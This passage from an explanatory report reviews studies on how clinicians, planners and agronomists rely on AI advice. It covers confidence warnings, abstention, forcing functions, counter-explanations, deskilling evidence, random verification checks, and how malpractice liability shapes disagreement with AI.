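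Behzad and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping people by their characteristics instead of by the model's answer. Even so, their decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the first model was right, on data where guessing would be 50% accurate. The first model was also correct for 90% of the people in its training data, compared with 80% of new people, so a record based on training cases would make a system look more accurate than it is.

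Unusual patients also have few similar cases. A record of 180 right out of 200 is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 85% to 93%, while 9 out of 10 is compatible with roughly 60% to 98%. A display that shows both as "90%" would hide how uncertain the second figure is, which a doctor with an unusual patient needs to know.

### Why the system is unsure

A doctor who sees a low confidence score knows to be careful but not what to do next, which depends partly on why the score is low. Several treatments may be about equally good, or the patient may be unlike anyone in the training data. Researchers call the uncertainty aleatoric when the case is truly ambiguous and epistemic when the model lacks knowledge. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

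LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians about this distinction without using the technical terms. The survey concerned AI agents that prescribe drugs without a clinician reviewing each decision. A bill in Congress would allow this, and Utah is testing it for prescription renewals. Respondents imagined that an agent had passed a case to them because its confidence was low. In one scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any. In the other, the agent's training data contained few similar patients.

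About 60% of respondents said that cases where several drugs were defensible and cases where the patient was unlike the AI's training data required fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have treated them the same. When several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted to see the competing options with the AI's relative confidence in each, and 15% wanted only the patient's clinical data. When the patient was unlike the training data, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted only the clinical data.

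If the evidence supports three drugs, a list of them is useful because the doctor can choose according to the patient's other conditions and preferences. But the model's ranking of the drugs is as doubtful as its first choice if its training data included hardly any similar patients. LaRocco and colleagues argue that the screen should show no recommendation in that case, because doctors may defer to one even if it comes with a warning.

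Knowing the reason would also help clinicians who face an unfamiliar disease and can't tell whether it was common or rare in the tool's training data. A reliable warning that the patient is unlike the training data would resolve that uncertainty. The clinician would still have no answer, which may be why more than a third of respondents wanted to see the options anyway. A doubtful list could remind a doctor of a forgotten drug or stop them from thinking of others. The survey measured preferences, so it can't show which happens more often.

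The respondents also considered unreliable warnings more dangerous than none. They compared the safety of agents that pass on low-confidence cases with that of an agent that never does, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe and higher scores meant safer. An agent with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, while one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06.

A warning can also affect how much people blame the clinician. In another scenario, the AI passed a case to a clinician, who agreed with its recommendation, and the patient had a serious reaction to the drug. Respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible when the AI had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence. The difference was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5, but it suggests that a low score both informs doctors and makes it harder for them to say they had no reason to check.

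### Nurse planners who misread the warning

People have to understand a warning before they can use it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who had long experience of drawing up shifts, and four were nurses. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. In some versions, a shaded band around the forecast line showed the range in which the true value would probably fall. A wider band meant a less certain forecast.

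Participants were very good at finding the days when the plan needed changing, but much worse at finding the days with the most or least uncertainty. On a measure that accounts for both missed and wrongly chosen days, where 1 is perfect, they averaged about 0.95 for the first task but only 0.31 and 0.38 for the two uncertainty questions. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of where it was widest or narrowest. A planner who does this will mistake a busy day for an uncertain one. The tool included a note explaining how to read the band, but participants still made these errors.

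Some participants also saw no use for the uncertainty information. "What do I do with the uncertainty?" one asked. Another said that it was "not much use" to an experienced planner, but added that they would schedule extra staff on a day when absences were hard to predict. Nine participants wanted the tool to explain its forecasts, such as why it had singled out a particular date. Planners could do more with a reason, since they might know about a local holiday or a wave of illness missing from the model's data.

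With the uncertainty band, participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Rollwagen and colleagues treat this as a drawback, but lower confidence is appropriate if a forecast is uncertain. However, many participants couldn't tell which days were uncertain, so they had no basis for being less confident about those days in particular.

Another version added a track record comparing last month's forecasts with the care patients had actually needed. Average confidence was 4.4, not significantly different from either other version. Participants were better at finding the day with the most uncertain absences but somewhat worse at finding the least uncertain care demand. They always saw this version last, so practice may explain the improvement. The track record covered only about ten days and didn't pick out days similar to the one in question, so it was closer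 to a general accuracy figure than to the records in the income experiment.

The staff also judged six suggested shift changes with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. They accepted about 4.5 of the six in each case. Eye tracking showed that when they had explanations, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the shift plan, where they could have checked it. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured the staff and partly replaced checking. They didn't measure whether the staff accepted bad suggestions, so the shift in attention may have been harmless.

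### Systems that sometimes give no advice

A system can abstain, withholding a doubtful answer instead of showing it with a warning. This avoids the problem in the film experiments, where people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had seen an answer. But abstaining may also change how people treat the advice they do receive.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Some had an AI that always gave advice. Others had an AI that displayed "No advice available" for two decisions. The researchers told this group beforehand that the AI would make recommendations only when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice that differed from their first answer.

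| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice. The others became less willing, though that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. It depended on how skilled the experts felt, since their actual accuracy didn't explain it. A professional's reaction to abstention may therefore depend on how familiar the case is.

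The benefit seems to have come from preventing a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, those with the constant adviser accepted its advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With the abstaining adviser, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Experts rated the task half a point less mentally demanding on a five-point scale when the AI sometimes abstained. The researchers argue that people who trust their own judgment get tired of reconciling it with someone else's. But the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so there must be other reasons.

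All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The AI also abstained at random, so an abstention did not signal a doubtful case. In a real system that abstained in the wrong cases, the same increase in acceptance could be dangerous.

Suppose a system disagrees with confident experts on 100 cases and is wrong in 20 of them, and that the experts accept right and wrong advice equally often, at the rates in the table. If the system always advises, they will accept about 8 wrong recommendations. If it abstains in 20 cases, including 12 where it would be wrong, 8 errors remain and the experts accept about 4. But if it abstains in 20 cases at random, 16 errors remain and the experts accept between 8 and 9, slightly more than if it had never abstained. This is because they accept a larger share of a selective adviser's recommendations.

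### Errors that nothing flags

Traffic lights, track records and abstention help people resist wrong advice only if they flag enough of the system's errors, because they can also make people more willing to follow the advice that isn't flagged.

In the income experiment, the table's estimates suggest that a low confidence score made people about 12 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong prediction, and a high one made them about 9 points more likely. On these figures, a score has to be low for at least 43% of the errors to reduce over-reliance. For track records, the threshold is about 31%. Neither threshold is precise, and the gap between them may be due to chance. Both displays were low for half of the errors, but only because the researchers had chosen the cases that way.

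A system is least likely to reach such a threshold in unusual cases. The crop-mapping model described earlier remained highly confident when its images came from the wrong part of the season, even though its accuracy had fallen sharply. People may not correct for such failures. In the income experiment, participants who saw only the predictions followed the wrong ones 84% of the time in the misleadingly high cases and 62% in the low ones. The people whom the model confidently misjudged probably had characteristics that also misled human judges.

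Repeated runs of the crop model showed that a system may be able to detect an unusual case even when its confidence score is high. A similar test could trigger the warning that LaRocco's respondents wanted for patients unlike those in the training data. The warning would have to be selective, because doctors would soon ignore one that appeared for every patient with a rare disease, including those the system diagnosed correctly.

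A hospital can't tell from average results whether a warning works for patients with rare diseases. Before choosing a system, it could ask the supplier how many of the system's wrong answers on rare diseases came with a warning, and how many of its correct answers did. It should also ask how many cases those figures are based on, because a test on only a dozen such patients can't give a reliable answer.

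## Making users judge or check before they accept advice

Warnings and track records help only if the system can identify its own doubtful answers. Another approach is to make users do something before they accept any answer, such as recording their own diagnosis, waiting, reading an argument against the advice, or inspecting the vines. These steps can catch confident errors that nothing flags, but they also take time in the many cases where the advice is right.

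### Deciding first, or waiting

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision so that people think more carefully. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and having to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

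Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The first two rows of the table are published averages, and the last is calculated from them.

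| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs did much better than people who saw the advice immediately, but much worse than people without AI. They followed 48% of the wrong advice, while people who saw it immediately followed 64%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because they also rejected more good advice.

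If the table's differences are real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right. Forcing would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 5-point loss may be due to chance and the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious.

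The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Deciding first does have the practical advantage that a hospital can record the first answers and use them to calculate RAIR and RSR. But it doesn't fully protect against bad advice. The physicians who used CORA had all answered alone first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen its answer immediately, but the study didn't include a group that did.

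In an unfamiliar case, a doctor's first answer may be a guess, and having to record it could make the doctor defend it. A form that accepts "I don't know" would avoid this. It would also mark the case as needing a laboratory test or a colleague's opinion while the doctor is still unsure, since the AI's answer may remove that doubt, as it did for most people in the film experiments.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They did especially badly with people low in "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys mental effort). Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among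 the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient to remove, so the difference between them may appear only in harder tasks.

### Arguments against the AI's answer

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, answered again and learned the correct answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

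These ratings predicted how people treated the next piece of advice that contradicted their own judgment. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed some participants a counter-explanation only when their trust was above 8. A typical counter-explanation gave reasons why bronchitis was probably the right diagnosis and then mentioned another possibility.

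In the three versions of the experiment, one of them with doctors, over-reliance in these high-trust cases fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. In at least one version, the published ranges imply that people also rejected good advice less often, which is consistent with the text giving reasons both for and against the AI's advice. Some of the benefit may come from slowing down, because a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance among lay people.

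Counter-explanations worked less well when people saw them every time. In the version with an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop evaluating the explanations closely. That would be a problem for any hospital that always showed them.

Showing them only at the right moment is difficult too. The researchers knew how much each participant trusted the AI because they asked after every problem. When they tried to infer trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI, their estimates correlated with the actual ratings at only about 0.5. For unfamiliar cases, a more practical trigger might be a user's low confidence in their own first answer. Participants reported this confidence too, but the researchers didn't use it to decide when to intervene.

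The source of the counterargument also matters. In most of the experiments, GPT-4o had written one in advance for every possible answer. In a later test with 60 lay people, a language model had to produce its own. It reasoned through each question ten times, gave the most common answer, and used that answer's share of the ten as its confidence score. The counterargument came from one of the attempts that had reached the other answer. Over-reliance when trust was high fell from 56% to 42%. But if the model made the same mistake all ten times, it would have no counterargument to show, and its 100% confidence score would give users the least reason to suspect an error.

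### Showing where a system is weak

Ehsan and Riedl propose seamful explanations, which reveal a system's imperfections and can give users a reason to check an answer even when the model's confidence is high. For example, a vineyard app might display "trained on 40 photographs of this disease, all from Italy". An agronomist in Portugal could then decide that a diagnosis needs a laboratory test even if its confidence score is 95%. Similarly, a note that the crop-mapping model described earlier was trained only on American fields would have given users in Europe good reason to be careful.

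Unlike a waiting period, such a notice doesn't require the user to do anything. A designer could make the app require a sample or a second opinion whenever the disease is on a list of known weaknesses. However, developers can only disclose weaknesses they know about, and vendors may not want to advertise them. Ehsan and Riedl's robot experiment didn't test seamful explanations, so it is not evidence that such explanations help people reject wrong advice.

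### Delay, dislike and clicking through

The most obvious drawback of these designs is that they take time. A 30-second wait for each of 40 patients would add 20 minutes to a GP's day. That would not suit the British clinicians who insisted that the prescribing tool be simple to use.

People may also dislike the designs that protect them. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). The average differences in trust and willingness to use the system were small enough to be due to chance. But people who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that used a satisfaction survey to choose between displays might therefore pick the less safe one.

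Users can also check advice only superficially, and whether they do may depend on how much effort a real check takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving a hard maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand and when correct answers earned more money.

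On this view, clicking through is often a reasonable response to a check that takes a lot of work and rarely changes anything. Designers could make the check easier. If the app shows the agronomist which symptom to look for and where on the plant, the visit takes less time. The app could also ask for a close-up of a leaf from the vineyard, because an agronomist can tick a box labelled "I have inspected the vines" without inspecting them. The photo takes more work than the tick, but it is harder to fake and gives a colleague evidence to look at.

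### Testing people with unreliable advice

A design that only makes users ignore the AI can appear to protect them from bad advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposed a stress test that can detect this. The researcher measures how well people do a task, then exposes them to unreliable advice and measures how much of their performance they keep. The researcher also reports how they do with good advice, so that a design isn't judged effective just because it discourages people from using the AI at all.

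Liu tried the method on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In one, people chose chess moves with an AI's help, and for some of them its accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the first 20 of 30 trials. They had been choosing good moves 69.6% of the time. This fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and recovered only to 32.8% in the last five. The score for such a decline, called functional resilience here, is the average share of the earlier performance that people keep:

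(20.8/69.6 + 32.8/69.6) / 2 = 38.5%

Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not show the same collapse. They could still play about as well as before, but they kept following the adviser after its advice became bad. The same could happen to an agronomist who stops checking after a year of accurate alerts.

Liu compares people's answers before and after they see AI advice, with wrong advice scattered among the good. Each person judged 24 cases, and the AI was wrong in five. The table gives the results for art and dermatology. Non-experts answered the art questions, while the dermatology participants had an average of 15.5 years of experience in the field.

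| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| RSR (kept a right answer when the AI was wrong) | 67% | 85% |
| RAIR (adopted the AI's right answer when wrong themselves) | 31% | 10% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points in the dermatology group and 17 in the art group. The dermatology participants kept most of their right answers, but when they were wrong, they also rejected the AI's correction nine times out of ten. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have gotten 19 of 24 answers right, or 79%. To match that, they would have needed to be right in about 88% of the cases with correct advice. In the art study, people who did better with wrong advice tended to do worse with correct advice, but this link was weaker in the dermatology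 study.

The tasks and the people both differed, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise caused the smaller loss. Everyone also answered before seeing the advice, which is one of the protective designs, and the losses might be larger without it.

Recording users' answers before they see the advice is especially important for unfamiliar cases. In a trip-planning study, participants' accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% depending on the version of the task, but most of that variation existed before they saw the advice. A doctor who gets a rare disease wrong after bad advice might also have got it wrong alone, in which case making the doctor more resistant to AI wouldn't help.

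Another of Liu's examples suggests that showing people their own limits may not be enough. Among participants who had misjudged their own performance, a tutorial reduced the average error in their estimates from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. But it had no detectable effect on their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was a drop of 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 9-point drop to a 6-point gain.

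### Do professionals lose skills they stop using?

A forcing step can only bring out knowledge the user has. If professionals lose skills through long use of AI, their first answers will get worse, and recording those answers will provide less protection. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025).

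Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had an average of 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the date determined whether it was on or off. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

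Such a large change in such experienced doctors over such a short time is one reason to look for other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to treat more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

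In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, more than on the days without AI but fewer than the 28.4% before its introduction. If the AI helped and only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. The lower rate could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if something else had lowered detection for everyone. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change.

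In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably detects polyps, doctors may give less attention to finding them and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this is dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and said that better studies must determine whether the effect is real.

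A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
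| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors' detection rate after AI extends down to about 23%, a drop of 5 points, so the result doesn't rule out a real decline. The AI also didn't help them while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

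Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. An effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether would suggest reduced attention more than lost skill. A doctor used to software checking the screen might search less carefully on a day when it is off.

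The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Neither that study nor the Norwegian trial tests the vineyard agronomists' fear that students who grow up with AI might never develop a "clinical eye", because both measured doctors who had already learned to work without AI.

### Checking 15 diagnoses in every 100

A student in the vineyard focus group suggested a remedy borrowed from manufacturing quality control. The user would have to confirm at least 15 of every 100 diagnoses in the field. Porfírio and colleagues interpret this as a random sample and stress that nobody has tested the figure.

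Suppose that 5 of the 100 diagnoses are wrong and that a visit always reveals an error. The chance that all 15 checks miss them is

(85/100) × (84/99) × (83/98) × (82/97) × (81/96) = 44%

The first fraction is the chance that the first wrong diagnosis is among the 85 unchecked ones, the second is the chance that the next wrong diagnosis is too, and so on. The agronomist therefore has a 56% chance of finding at least one error. The table shows how that chance changes with the number of errors and checks.

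| Wrong diagnoses out of 100 | 5 checks | 15 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 28% | 51% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% | 84% |
| 10 | 42% | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 68% | 97% | over 99% |

With five errors, the agronomist would need 45 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, and finding one still leaves the others. On average, 15 random checks catch 15% of the errors, or 0.75 out of five. That is 20 visits for each error caught, or 100 visits if there is only one error in 100.

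Random checks are better at showing how reliable the system is. After 1,000 diagnoses, an agronomist would have made 150 checks. If eight found errors, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 10%. If the rate jumped to 20% because of a new disease or an unusual spring, the next 15 checks would almost certainly find at least one error, and three on average. The results could also serve as a track record displayed with new alerts.

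This all assumes that a visit is enough to show whether the system was right. If the agronomist recognises only half of the errors on seeing the vines, the chance of finding at least one falls from 56% to 33%. Agronomists are most likely to miss errors involving unfamiliar diseases or infections that don't show yet, so some of the checks should include a laboratory test. The sample should also include vineyards that the system classifies as healthy, because otherwise the checks will never find a disease it missed.

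Aiming the checks at the riskiest diagnoses would catch more errors. Suppose 20 of the 100 diagnoses concern diseases the agronomist rarely sees, and three of these are wrong. The other 80 are routine, with high confidence scores, and two are wrong.

| How to choose the 15 diagnoses | Errors caught on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 0.75 | 56% |
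| At random from the 20 unfamiliar ones | 2.25 | 99% |
| At random from the 80 routine, confident ones | 0.38 | 34% |
| 10 from the unfamiliar ones, 5 from all the rest | 1.7 | 92% |

Checking only unfamiliar diseases catches the most errors in this example, but if the system mistakes a rare disease for ordinary mildew, nobody will check the diagnosis because it looks routine. Adding a few random checks takes little extra work and gives some chance of catching such errors.

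Porfírio and colleagues suggest that the system should require field checks of routine, high-confidence predictions. In the example, this catches the fewest errors, as it would with any system that is usually right when its scores are high. But the checks are mainly meant to keep the clinical eye in use, which they can do without finding any errors.

They do need to make the agronomist think, because someone who arrives knowing that the app has diagnosed mildew will look for mildew. For practice, the app could name the vineyard, withhold its diagnosis until the agronomist has entered one, and then show both. This would combine the field check with deciding first, and record how well the agronomist diagnoses without help.

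Even so, routine checks would mostly give practice with common diseases. If a disease accounts for 1% of an agronomist's 500 diagnoses a year, a 15% random sample will include it less than once a year on average. To stay able to recognise it, the agronomist would need to study confirmed photographs or visit vineyards where it is known to occur.

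## Liability, law and the standing to disagree with a system

When professionals disagree with AI advice, whether they act on the disagreement depends partly on what happens to people who overrule a system and turn out to be wrong. The vineyard agronomists believed that having to answer to farmers would keep them checking, an effect that Porfírio and colleagues call a social firewall. But *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research with mock jurors suggesting that liability can also make it safer for a doctor to go along with the AI.

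### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the main study in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they recruited more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one against a radiologist who had missed a cancer in a patient who then died. Each participant read one version of one case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

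The versions differed in what the AI had found and in whether participants learned how often it was wrong. Some learned that half of its alarms were false, and others learned that 1% of its all-clears were wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
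|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist dismissed a correct AI alarm than when there was no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share didn't differ significantly from the version without AI. The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the study shows a penalty for disagreeing with AI when it is right, not for disagreeing in general. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm has no injured patient and normally faces no lawsuit.

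Radiologists faced harsh judgments in hindsight long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes this hindsight bias and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. An AI alarm makes a miss even harder to defend, because it proves that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

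Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is never wrong, and that learning its error rates corrects this. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI look reliable. Both figures happened to help the defence, because a doctor has an excuse for ignoring an alarm when false alarms are frequent and for trusting an all-clear when misses are rare. If only 5% of the alarms had been false, telling jurors so might have hurt the radiologist. The 50% figure is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because an even chance of a brain bleed is a good reason to look at the scan again.

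### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein's group then tested whether a doctor's working routine affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI alarm for a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the alarm, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for the earlier case without AI.

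Deciding first, which gives users some protection against wrong advice, may therefore also protect them in court. The patient was no better off in this case, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The study can't show whether jurors gave credit for the extra reading or for forming an independent opinion. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether the routine would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

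Reading every scan twice takes time that a busy department may not have. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird believes current incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The patient then goes through the discomfort and anxiety of further tests.

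### Four outcomes for the doctor

The consequences depend on whether the doctor follows or overrides the AI, whether the AI is right, and whether it raised an alarm. The table uses the brain bleed figures without disclosed error rates.

| | AI raises an alarm | AI finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows, AI right | Bleed found | Healthy patient goes home |
| Doctor follows, AI wrong | Unnecessary tests or delayed treatment | Missed bleed; 50.0% side with the patient |
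| Doctor overrides, AI right | Missed bleed; 72.9% side with the patient | Unnecessary tests |
| Doctor overrides, AI wrong | Patient avoids unnecessary tests | Doctor finds a bleed that the AI missed |

If the AI finds nothing, fear of blame encourages doctors to check its result. A doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear may lose a lawsuit, while one who orders an unnecessary scan is unlikely to face one. If the AI raises an alarm, the same fear encourages doctors to defer to it, because dismissing the alarm is the only choice that could lead to a missed bleed. Liability therefore pushes doctors to treat the patient as ill in both situations, whether or not the AI is right. The agronomists, who feared a missed disease more than a false alarm, were under similar pressure.

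The figures give a rough idea of how much an alarm adds to this pressure. Suppose that a radiologist working without AI is willing to call a scan clear if the chance of a bleed is at most 2%. To keep the same risk of losing a lawsuit after an AI alarm, the radiologist would have to lower that limit to

2% × 56.3/72.9 = 1.5%

This is a fairly small change, but the calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to sue in both situations. A dismissed alarm in the medical record could well make them more likely to sue. Doctors may also fear a lawsuit more than the odds justify.

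Radiologists can defer to a tool in this way without trusting it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* found that only two of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who disbelieved an alarm could still order another scan for self-protection. Following a false alarm can also cause harm. The patient in the brain bleed case received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, and a doctor who wrongly believed there was a bleed would withhold it from a stroke patient who needed it.

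Even when fear of a lawsuit leads people to check, they may not check well. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, so the clinicians had no lawsuit to fear, but the result is a reason to doubt that higher stakes alone lead people to find more errors.

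### Standard care and the AI's backing

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared following and rejecting the same AI advice, whereas the radiology experiments compared different AI findings. It described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

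The researchers analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

| AI's recommendation and doctor's decision | Dose given | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
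| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

All three groups rated doctors lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, ratings did not differ significantly between doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among Americans in 2020. Neither experiment supports some legal scholars' fear that the law would punish doctors for following unconventional AI advice.

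Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows how much the AI's agreement affected their ratings. Among American adults, agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for both the standard dose (from 5.03 to 5.45) and the nonstandard dose (from 4.74 to 5.16). Among German physicians, it raised the rating by 0.24 points for the standard dose, which could be due to chance, and by 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose. Replacing juries with medical experts might therefore not remove the pressure to agree with AI, though these physicians came from four academic hospitals and may judge differently from experienced court experts.

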